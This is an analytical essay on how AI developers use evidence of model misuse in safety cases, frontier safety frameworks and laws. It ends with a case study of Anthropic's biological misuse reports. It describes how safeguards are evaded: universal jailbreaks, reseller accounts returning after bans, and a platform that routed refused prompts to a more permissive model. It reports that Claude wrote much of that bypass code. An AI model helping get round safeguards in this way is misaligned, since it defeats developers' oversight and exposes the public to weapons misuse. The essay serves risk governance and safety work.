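In its September report, Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. How reassuring this is depends on whether Anthropic would have found such activity if it existed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor begins by thinking there is a 30% chance that somebody has misused the models for hacking. Let *d* be the chance that investigators would detect the misuse if it existed, and assume that they never mistake innocent use for an attack. If they find nothing, the revised probability is:

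0.3 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

If detection is 60% likely, this comes to 0.12 ÷ 0.82, or about 15%, which gives the assessor good reason to worry less. If detection is only 10% likely, it comes to 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or about 28%, so the search has barely changed the estimate. Five empty searches, each with a 10% chance of detection, would lower the figure to about 20%, but only if they were independent, and a detector that misses a method once will probably miss it again.

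Nobody outside Anthropic knows which detection rate is more accurate. The company could estimate its actual rate by having testers run disguised attacks on practice networks through ordinary accounts, without warning its investigators, and counting how many attacks the investigators caught.

Attackers may also have had few chances to misuse these models. The criminal who was after an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all of them failed. Restricted access can prevent misuse, but it also makes the absence of recorded misuse weak evidence about the risk of a wider release. Suppose one account in 10,000 would be used for a serious attack. With 1,000 approved accounts, a developer with perfect detection would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no attacks. With a million accounts, it should expect around 100.

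Limited access can't be the whole explanation for Fable, because Zhipu's researchers reached that model and Anthropic noticed. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may be right, but an empty record is equally consistent with strong safeguards, limited access and poor detection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of recorded harm from robots may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. It recommends considering field evidence alongside how much the robots were used and how much of that use was monitored.

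### A template that turns safeguard tests into an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published model of a misuse safety case. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer must show that the safeguarded model adds less than a set amount of expected harm. In the paper, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

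The developer makes three main claims. The first is that the model could push risk over the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. The second is that risk from that route stays below the limit while the safeguards are in place and the company follows its own procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Most of the evidence supports the middle claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Testers can continue after a ban, but the developer separately estimates how long a banned attacker would need to get a new account and adds that to the recorded time.

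The extra time goes into a model of the attacker's chances. If a novice would have a certain chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes 20 days, the novice reaches that chance only after 50 days. Many people will give up before then. The expected annual harm is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success. In it, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model available and again with no model, and the difference is the uplift.

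In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success causes $200 million in damage. If 1% of attempts succeed without the model and 1.5% succeed with the safeguarded model, the uplift is 100 × 0.005 × $200 million, or $100 million a year. If the safeguards failed completely and 5% of attempts succeeded, the uplift would be $800 million a year. If there were 300 attempts a year instead of 100, both uplift figures would triple, however well the developer had tested its safeguards.

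Experts supply several of these numbers by judgement, and a developer's records of misuse could improve some of them.

| Quantity | Source in the template | What misuse records could add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement | Number of users who made sustained attempts | The developer has to estimate how many it missed |
| Time people are willing to spend | Expert judgement | How long real users kept trying | A ban cuts the record short |
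| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement | Results of attackers who were refused or banned | The developer rarely sees what they did next |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Losses in comparable incidents | Victims hold the information |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team tests | Time from a real user's first refusal to the first useful answer | The quickest evaders may never trigger a refusal |
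| Set of harmful requests | Threat-model experts | Requests that real attackers made | Many look innocent out of context |

Threat reports could contribute most easily to the set of requests that a red team tests. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the model is protected. But real attackers break their work into ordinary-looking pieces and invent cover stories. A red team that tested only openly harmful requests could therefore overestimate how long evasion takes.

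The template also requires the developer to keep testing after release and to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading over the limit. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which may be too optimistic if criminals share or sell it. They call the month arbitrary and accept that the approach is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm or where harm follows quickly. Hacking often fits that description, since a three-hour intrusion would be over long before a correction that could take a month.

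### Risk models that use incident data

Murray and colleagues built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate risk without AI, they used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, relying mostly on data from before attackers widely adopted AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they used AI models' scores on two sets of hacking tests. Nine security experts converted the scores into changes in risk for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates at scale.

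Incident data therefore supply the "without AI" half of the comparison, while test scores and opinion supply the "with AI" half. Developers' threat reports describe attackers who have AI, so they could add incident data to the second half. They might help most with the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, because experts' estimates of these varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success. That difference is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Developers' logs are also one of the few records of attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that many organisations keep data on their breaches private and that attackers do not report their attempts.

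In the models, AI increased risk in seven of the nine kinds of attack, by making attacks both more frequent and more effective. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so a full risk estimate would also need to include the effect of safeguards, which is the main subject of Clymer and colleagues' template.

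Anterola and colleagues come closer to combining them. They multiply the volume of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and may be higher for a model that anyone can download. All the values are their own illustrative guesses, which they want to replace with incident data, expert estimates and audited measurements of safeguards. They found too little evidence to calculate a figure for biological weapons.

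Recorded incidents can fall far short of total damage. Their starting point for cybercrime is worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The two figures cover different places and count different things, so the gap reflects more than under-reporting. But a model that used only the recorded losses would start from a figure about 30 times smaller than theirs.

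*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses. This works only if the earlier analysis includes claims specific enough to be proved wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines an argument that a model is unable to pursue hidden aims, recommends listing in advance the events that require a new assessment, including new threat intelligence. A developer using Clymer and colleagues' template could make such a list precise by committing to reopen the case if investigators found more misuse attempts in a year than the developer had assumed, or a novice who got past the safeguards faster than the best member of the red team.

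## What frameworks and laws tell developers to do with misuse evidence

None of the four companies' safety frameworks requires the company to reopen a formal risk assessment just because it has caught someone misusing a model. All four allow it, and OpenAI comes closest to having a rule that requires it, largely because of European law.

The companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the fourth revision since the company rewrote the policy in February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier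 Safety Framework in September 2025. Microsoft's framework, also called the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from February 2025.

### The misuse harms that can affect a rating

Anthropic's policy has two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage and use them. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026.

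Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so none of the intrusions in its threat reports could show that a model had crossed one. The threshold for AI that automates research covers hacking indirectly. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that it doesn't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

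Anthropic does assess hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California law. The framework lists cyber offence alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A serious hacking case could therefore affect a formal assessment without appearing in the risk reports Anthropic publishes under its main policy.

OpenAI's governance framework divides cyber risk into three tiers:

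- In Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or materially assists attacks that use known methods.
- In Tier 2, it gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- In Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

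OpenAI gives "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example of Tier 1, its lowest tier. If the criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 had used an OpenAI model, the number of victims would not have moved the model to a higher tier, but the extent to which it ran the break-ins by itself might have. An assessor using a threat report to assign a model to a tier therefore needs a precise account of which steps the model took, and many published cases don't provide one.

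The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, but has no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

The legal definition behind OpenAI's framework excludes most ordinary crime because it covers only a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For example, the 25,000 people who talked to AI personas on the Chinese dating apps would have had to lose an average of $40,000 each to reach that sum, and all their losses would have had to count as one incident.

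The thresholds also affect what a model should be compared with. For known chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Because both dates are fixed, a company can't keep a model below these thresholds by pointing out that a malicious user could have got the same help from a rival's model in 2026.

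### Whether misuse counts as evidence

OpenAI's governance framework is the most explicit about using misuse evidence. It lists post-release monitoring, insights from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for a risk assessment. It also names threat intelligence as a way to find out whether a released model needs more safeguards.

Under another provision, OpenAI treats the abilities that testers draw out of a model before release as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. So if testers placed a model in Tier 1 and investigators later found it automating whole attacks on well-defended companies, OpenAI should give the investigators' evidence precedence over the test results.

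Anthropic's policy is vaguer. Each risk report must include the results of capability tests and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. It must also discuss how effective the safeguards are, and misuse cases fit most naturally there. Anthropic names threat intelligence only as one of its protections against chemical and biological misuse, used to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks.

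Misuse evidence can still affect the risk rating by showing how well the safeguards work. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that users can't reliably and sustainably get round their protections. A confirmed case of somebody doing so for weeks would contradict that argument.

Anthropic has described in much more detail how a misuse case would lead to better safeguards. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Staff would regularly update the classifiers using what they learned from monitoring, incidents and hired testers. If they could not fix a jailbreak immediately, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. The plans have no equivalent procedure for revising an estimate of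 risk.

If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company asks for a safety case before making it generally available. The case must cover how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. Threat reports are relevant to both, although the framework lets the people preparing the case choose the evidence. Microsoft commits to monitoring for abuse and to giving employees, customers and outsiders ways to report serious incidents. It says it will respond with mitigations where appropriate, so the clearest use for misuse evidence here, too, is in changing the safeguards.

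### What triggers an update

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model when it publicly releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Version 3.3 refined these rules, but both triggers still depend on the model itself, so neither applies if criminals discover a much more harmful way to use an existing one.

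Anthropic's public analysis of a serious misuse case could come about seven months after investigators find it. Each risk report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If investigators find the case the day after that date, Anthropic may publish the report a month later without mentioning it, and the next report may not appear for another six months. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the developer's limit only three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

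Anthropic can add new safeguards without waiting for a report. The policy also requires the company to keep its protections in line with its most recent description of them, or to report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next risk report. But a deviation is a change in what Anthropic does, so an attacker defeating a classifier that is running exactly as described would not count as one.

Anthropic's policy is stricter about reviewing some of the company's past decisions. If Anthropic has started using a new model internally between reports, the next report may have to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. A similar rule for public releases would guarantee misuse evidence a place in the assessment.

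OpenAI's framework has a rule that could apply directly to misuse. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI decides what counts as material, but the framework's examples include a serious incident and a change in how people use the model that materially increases risk. Misuse could meet this test without being a serious incident. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a model's cyber risk because its classifiers stopped automated attacks, several confirmed automated attacks would undermine that reasoning even if the victims lost little.

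OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. Under the first exception, OpenAI could leave a report unchanged even as evidence of misuse grows, since criminals can get better at using a model that has not changed. It would then have to rely on the rule about undermined reasoning, or on the lighter tests it may run when it suspects that a model's risk has changed.

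Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It publishes reports on individual models on the same schedule, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its framework also allows staff to revise a safety case after release as they test the safeguards further or change their threat models, and a misuse case could prompt such a change. Microsoft assesses models at certain stages of development and discusses every six months whether its framework needs improving.

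OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was revising its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Constantin attributes the revision to two developments. OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might be critically capable at hacking, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes both developments as signs of growing risk. The break-in had a real victim, but OpenAI's own model caused it. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

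OpenAI also ties its work on safety cases to its own decisions about models. Its September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. The reviews it described in November also take place before release, and so before customers can misuse the model. OpenAI now monitors models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), so more evidence of misuse should become available. To use that evidence in a safety case, the company would have to keep the case open to revision after the last review.

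### Who decides

At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share the result with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. An argument from marginal risk is that a company's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models exist anyway. If Anthropic responded to an alarming misuse case by relying heavily on the argument that the attackers could have switched to a rival, its executives could no longer approve the report by themselves.

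External reviewers could ask for misuse data. Anthropic wants them to comment on whether a risk report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is and where they disagree. But the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the risk reports' transparency, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is a particular problem for misuse, because outsiders can test a released model themselves but can't search its customers' conversations.

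OpenAI's main advisory body is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's announcement of its current Preparedness Framework, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has oversight.

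Seven people or groups at OpenAI can propose changes to the governance framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The head of threat intelligence isn't on the list, although investigators could presumably take their findings to someone who is.

At Google, councils drawn from Google and Google DeepMind review the response when a model reaches a warning level. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision.

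### What the laws add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives field evidence a larger role than the companies' own rules do. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and all four companies have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories monitor their models after release. The chapter suggests methods such as looking for patterns of use in known malware, public forums and social media.

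OpenAI's rule about undermined reasoning comes from this chapter, which is broader than OpenAI's summary of it. The code's examples of reasons to update a model report include serious incidents and near misses involving either the model itself or a similar one. A campaign that a developer stops before it does much damage is arguably a near miss. Because the examples cover similar models, Anthropic's threat reports could give OpenAI a reason to revisit its own assessment, and vice versa.

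The duty to report incidents to the authorities is narrower because it depends on harm. It covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If an extortionist used a model to steal patients' records, the developer might have to report a breach of rights, but it would first have to decide whether the model had led to the breach. If the developer banned the extortionist before any theft, it would probably have nothing to report.

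California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. Misuse qualifies when a catastrophic risk has materialized and caused harm. The law defines such a risk by the same figures, either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

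The extortion of 17 organisations would fail both tests. A person directed the campaign, and even if every victim had paid $500,000, the total of $8.5 million would have been less than 1% of the threshold. The espionage operation in which people approved four to six decisions per target would probably fail the oversight test too. The legislation that Anthropic (2026) recommended in June would keep to California's definition of catastrophic risk.

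SB 53 also imposes financial penalties on companies that break the commitments in their published frameworks. This makes existing promises more credible, but it may discourage new ones. A company that promised to reopen its risk assessment after a certain number of misuse cases could be fined for failing to do so, but it would face little risk of a fine if it had only promised to consider all relevant evidence.

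New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. Unauthorised use of a model could count if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so some disrupted campaigns might have qualified. The final law uses California's term instead.

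Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers. These audits could help with misuse evidence if auditors can see internal case files, because they could then compare the investigators' findings with what the company's assessors wrote.

### Dynamic safety cases

The laws and frameworks mostly leave a developer to decide after the event whether a misuse case matters. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer instead decide in advance what evidence would call each claim in its safety case into question.

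The method comes from self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in a safety case, each with a limit. If one claim is that a car's sensors miss a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of encounters, engineers count the misses on the road. When the count goes over the limit, the claim is false as it stands, even if the car has never hit anyone.

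Cârlan and colleagues combine these indicators with safety arguments written in a form that software can check. The software records which claims depend on which evidence. When an indicator crosses its limit or evidence goes out of date, the software marks the affected claim and everything that depends on it. People then decide whether to repair the argument, strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

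The method suits disrupted campaigns because it doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. A developer could use it for misuse with limits like these, which are invented:

| Claim in the safety case | What the developer measures | When it reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the safeguards takes at least 20 days | Time from a user's first refusal to the first useful prohibited answer | One confirmed user takes less than 20 days |
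| Investigators find most attacks within a week | Share of planted test attacks that they find in a week | The share falls below 80% |
| Fewer than 100 people a year make a serious attempt | Confirmed serious attempts in the past 12 months | The count goes above 50 |

The last limit is 50 because this developer thinks it detects about half of all attempts. If it detects only a quarter, 50 confirmed attempts would mean 200 actual ones, and the alarm would come far too late. The developer therefore needs the planted attacks in the second row to interpret the count in the third.

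Chance can also set off an alarm. If investigators normally confirm 40 attempts a year, the count would exceed 50 by chance alone in about one year in 20. That rate is tolerable if reopening a claim means a week of checking, but a company would resist it if every alarm meant withdrawing a product. It seems better to make the first response quick and compulsory, and to leave major decisions until somebody has looked at the evidence.

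A more basic weakness is that indicators can only test claims someone has written down. Cârlan and colleagues leave open whether the original argument is correct. If nobody has thought of attackers who use stolen customer keys, no indicator will count them. Threat reports can reveal such gaps, but only if the people responsible for the safety case read them.

All four companies set triggers for capabilities in advance. Google DeepMind sets alert levels on its tests, Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI specifies test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Anthropic has a trigger based on events outside the test suite. Its threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits it has been hard to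 make workable. A limit on the number of confirmed jailbreaks would be much easier to measure, but none of the four frameworks contains a numerical trigger for misuse.

OpenAI's governance framework is the closest to the proposal. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The EU code calls for the same record and treats it as a reason to update the model report if one of those conditions occurs. If OpenAI defined the conditions as limits on specific measurements, including measurements of misuse, it would have most of a dynamic safety case. It could publish the conditions without revealing how its detectors work, and outsiders could then compare them with its threat reports.

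### The four frameworks compared

The table covers the companies' own frameworks. Their commitments under the EU code are additional, except where OpenAI has written them into its governance framework.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) |
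|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which misuse harms does it rate? | Chemical and biological weapons | Weapons of mass destruction and hacking; covers manipulation without tiers | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction and hacking |
| Does it name real-world misuse as evidence? | For safeguards, through threat intelligence on jailbreaks; otherwise "as appropriate" | Yes, through post-release monitoring and incident investigations | Indirectly, through the likelihood of misuse | Indirectly, through abuse monitoring and incident reports |
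| What triggers an update between scheduled reports? | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined (EU models) | New capabilities or materially better performance; changes to threat models may also lead to a revised safety case | Stages in a model's development |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Google and Google DeepMind governance councils | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

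## Biological misuse cases set against Anthropic's formal risk argument

Chemical and biological weapons are the only kind of misuse that Anthropic both rates under its main policy and has documented among its own users. The company set out its formal risk argument in its February 2026 risk report, revised it in August, and described five cases of biological research in its September threat report. Readers can therefore check each claim in the argument against what real users did.

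### The February argument about known weapons

Anthropic assesses known weapons separately from new ones. For known weapons, it worries about individuals or small groups with limited resources, and it prioritizes diseases that could cause a pandemic. It considers chemical weapons less of a concern because a catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.

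Anthropic did not argue that its best models knew too little to help. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors, and Anthropic was unsure how well the scores would predict success in a real project lasting months. It had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report. For models at this level, the argument relies on safeguards:

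1. A person without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.
2. Real-time classifiers block the answers that such a person would need.
3. To get round the classifiers for that long, the person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed.
4. Effective universal jailbreaks are rarely public. Anthropic had earlier expected them to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and in February it knew of none since May 2025, when it launched its upgraded classifiers.

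Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible".

The estimate of one day in five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year, would be less reassuring if those days were consecutive. A novice would find it hard to use single days scattered through the year, but an unbroken stretch of that length could provide the weeks of help described in the first step. So it matters how long each jailbreak lasts as well as how often one appears. Anthropic's evidence was weaker on this point, because the company had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

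The first step is also open to doubt. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a single conversation could help an attacker a great deal if they were stuck on one problem. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that it couldn't be confident about this. It said its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, but that it was less sure of the protection if short conversations were enough.

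Weaker models, such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, need a different argument because their baseline protections don't include these classifiers. Anthropic claims that these models could give little help even to an attacker with unlimited access. Google DeepMind's term for this kind of argument is an inability case.

### What "threat intelligence" meant in that argument

Anthropic lists threat intelligence among its safeguards against known weapons. For this, it pays outside companies to search hidden parts of the internet for relevant universal jailbreaks, markets where people trade them, and leaked API keys. It is especially concerned about keys belonging to organisations it has exempted from the classifiers. This work is separate from the investigations behind Anthropic's threat reports. The searches can show what people are selling or sharing elsewhere, but not what users ask Claude.

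Offline monitoring, in which software examines conversations after they take place, could have brought users' behaviour into the argument. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report included it as a way to find jailbreaks. It can be more accurate than a real-time classifier because no user is waiting for the result. By February 2026 Anthropic had given it less priority, saying it had not found the method "actionable enough to prioritize".

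This makes the fourth step harder to support. Anthropic admitted that if its searches of private markets found no jailbreaks, it couldn't tell whether none existed or whether the searchers had failed to get into those markets. Someone who found a jailbreak and told nobody would be even harder to discover, and offline monitoring was one of the few measures that might have caught that person.

Anthropic also had evidence from outside hackers, more than 100 of whom were trying to break the classifiers each month for rewards of up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak. They tested their methods on eight harmful questions. But thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If one skilled team finds jailbreaks that a large group of paid hackers misses, the hackers' failures are weaker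 evidence that few jailbreaks exist.

### The separate argument about new weapons

Anthropic worries that teams with moderate resources and expert members might make new weapons far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. In February it rated this risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, and said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from AI would matter most.

The rating depended on the limits of Opus 4.6. PhD-level scientists who used it on a difficult virology task made an average of 5.6 critical errors, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out a dangerous level of ability. In a separate exercise, experts found the model a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. It could summarise papers and produce many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently offer original insights and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible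 ones.

The only safeguard Anthropic listed against this threat was continued monitoring of what its models could do. It had not extended its classifiers to cover all the relevant research because that could also block a great deal of beneficial science. So if an expert gets help with research that might contribute to a new weapon, no safeguard in this argument has failed. Such a case can still bear on other parts of the argument, such as who the threat actors are and how much the model helps them.

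### Five research projects

Anthropic believes its September threat report is the first in which a private company has published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. All five cases involve people who evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where customers can use Claude.

| Case | What the researcher wanted | Claude model | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
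| Chikungunya | A grant application for research that could make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Not named | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| Bird flu | Planning, data analysis and editing for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models, according to Anthropic |
| Poxviruses | A grant application for research on how these viruses evade immunity | Opus 5 | Did not block it |
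| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, mainly as medicines | Not named | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not named | Left the work largely unimpeded |

Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries to protect them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim.

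The same research can lead to a treatment or a weapon. The poxvirus application, for example, was a proposal to find out which viral genes suppress an immune defence and to confirm that removing one of them weakened the virus. That knowledge could help someone make a vaccine, or preserve the same function in a more dangerous virus. The venom researcher was explicitly looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue included molecules of a kind that causes paralysis.

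Anthropic also relied on evidence about the researchers' circumstances. The chikungunya application presented the project as civilian, but the work was to be done at a military research institute. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of some materials vague in quarterly progress reports. Either fact might have an innocent explanation, such as a shared laboratory or ordinary commercial secrecy. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors deliberately make dangerous work look legitimate, and that scientists may not know the real purpose of their own research. Both happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme. But if a hidden weapons programme would also look innocent, an innocent appearance can't help an investigator distinguish it from legitimate research.

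The five cases are also a selection. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Where the classifiers held

The chikungunya case supports the claim that classifiers block the most worrying requests. The blocked application is weak evidence on its own, because the block is what started the investigation. The investigators found better evidence in the platform that the application would normally have gone through, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the classifiers, and they had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. They would have had little reason to build it if the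 classifiers rarely blocked their customers' requests.

The same case is much less encouraging about bans. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to shut down the networks that disguised the users' location. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Developers using the misuse template by Clymer and colleagues have to estimate this delay, the time a banned attacker would need to get a new account. The novices in the template would probably take longer than a professional reseller, but a novice could buy access from a reseller.

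The platform's end users never lost access, because they reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. The operator also improved the system for avoiding refusals. Before releasing a new version, the developers ran a test that failed if prohibited prompts reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code after the developers described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

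Claude also helped edit papers or similar outputs from the chikungunya research. These described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, whereas the blocked application had proposed to enhance the virus. In February Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker could get significant help through seemingly harmless questions. Editing is probably well short of significant help, but the case shows that users can get some help with a project that the classifiers have blocked when it is described more mildly.

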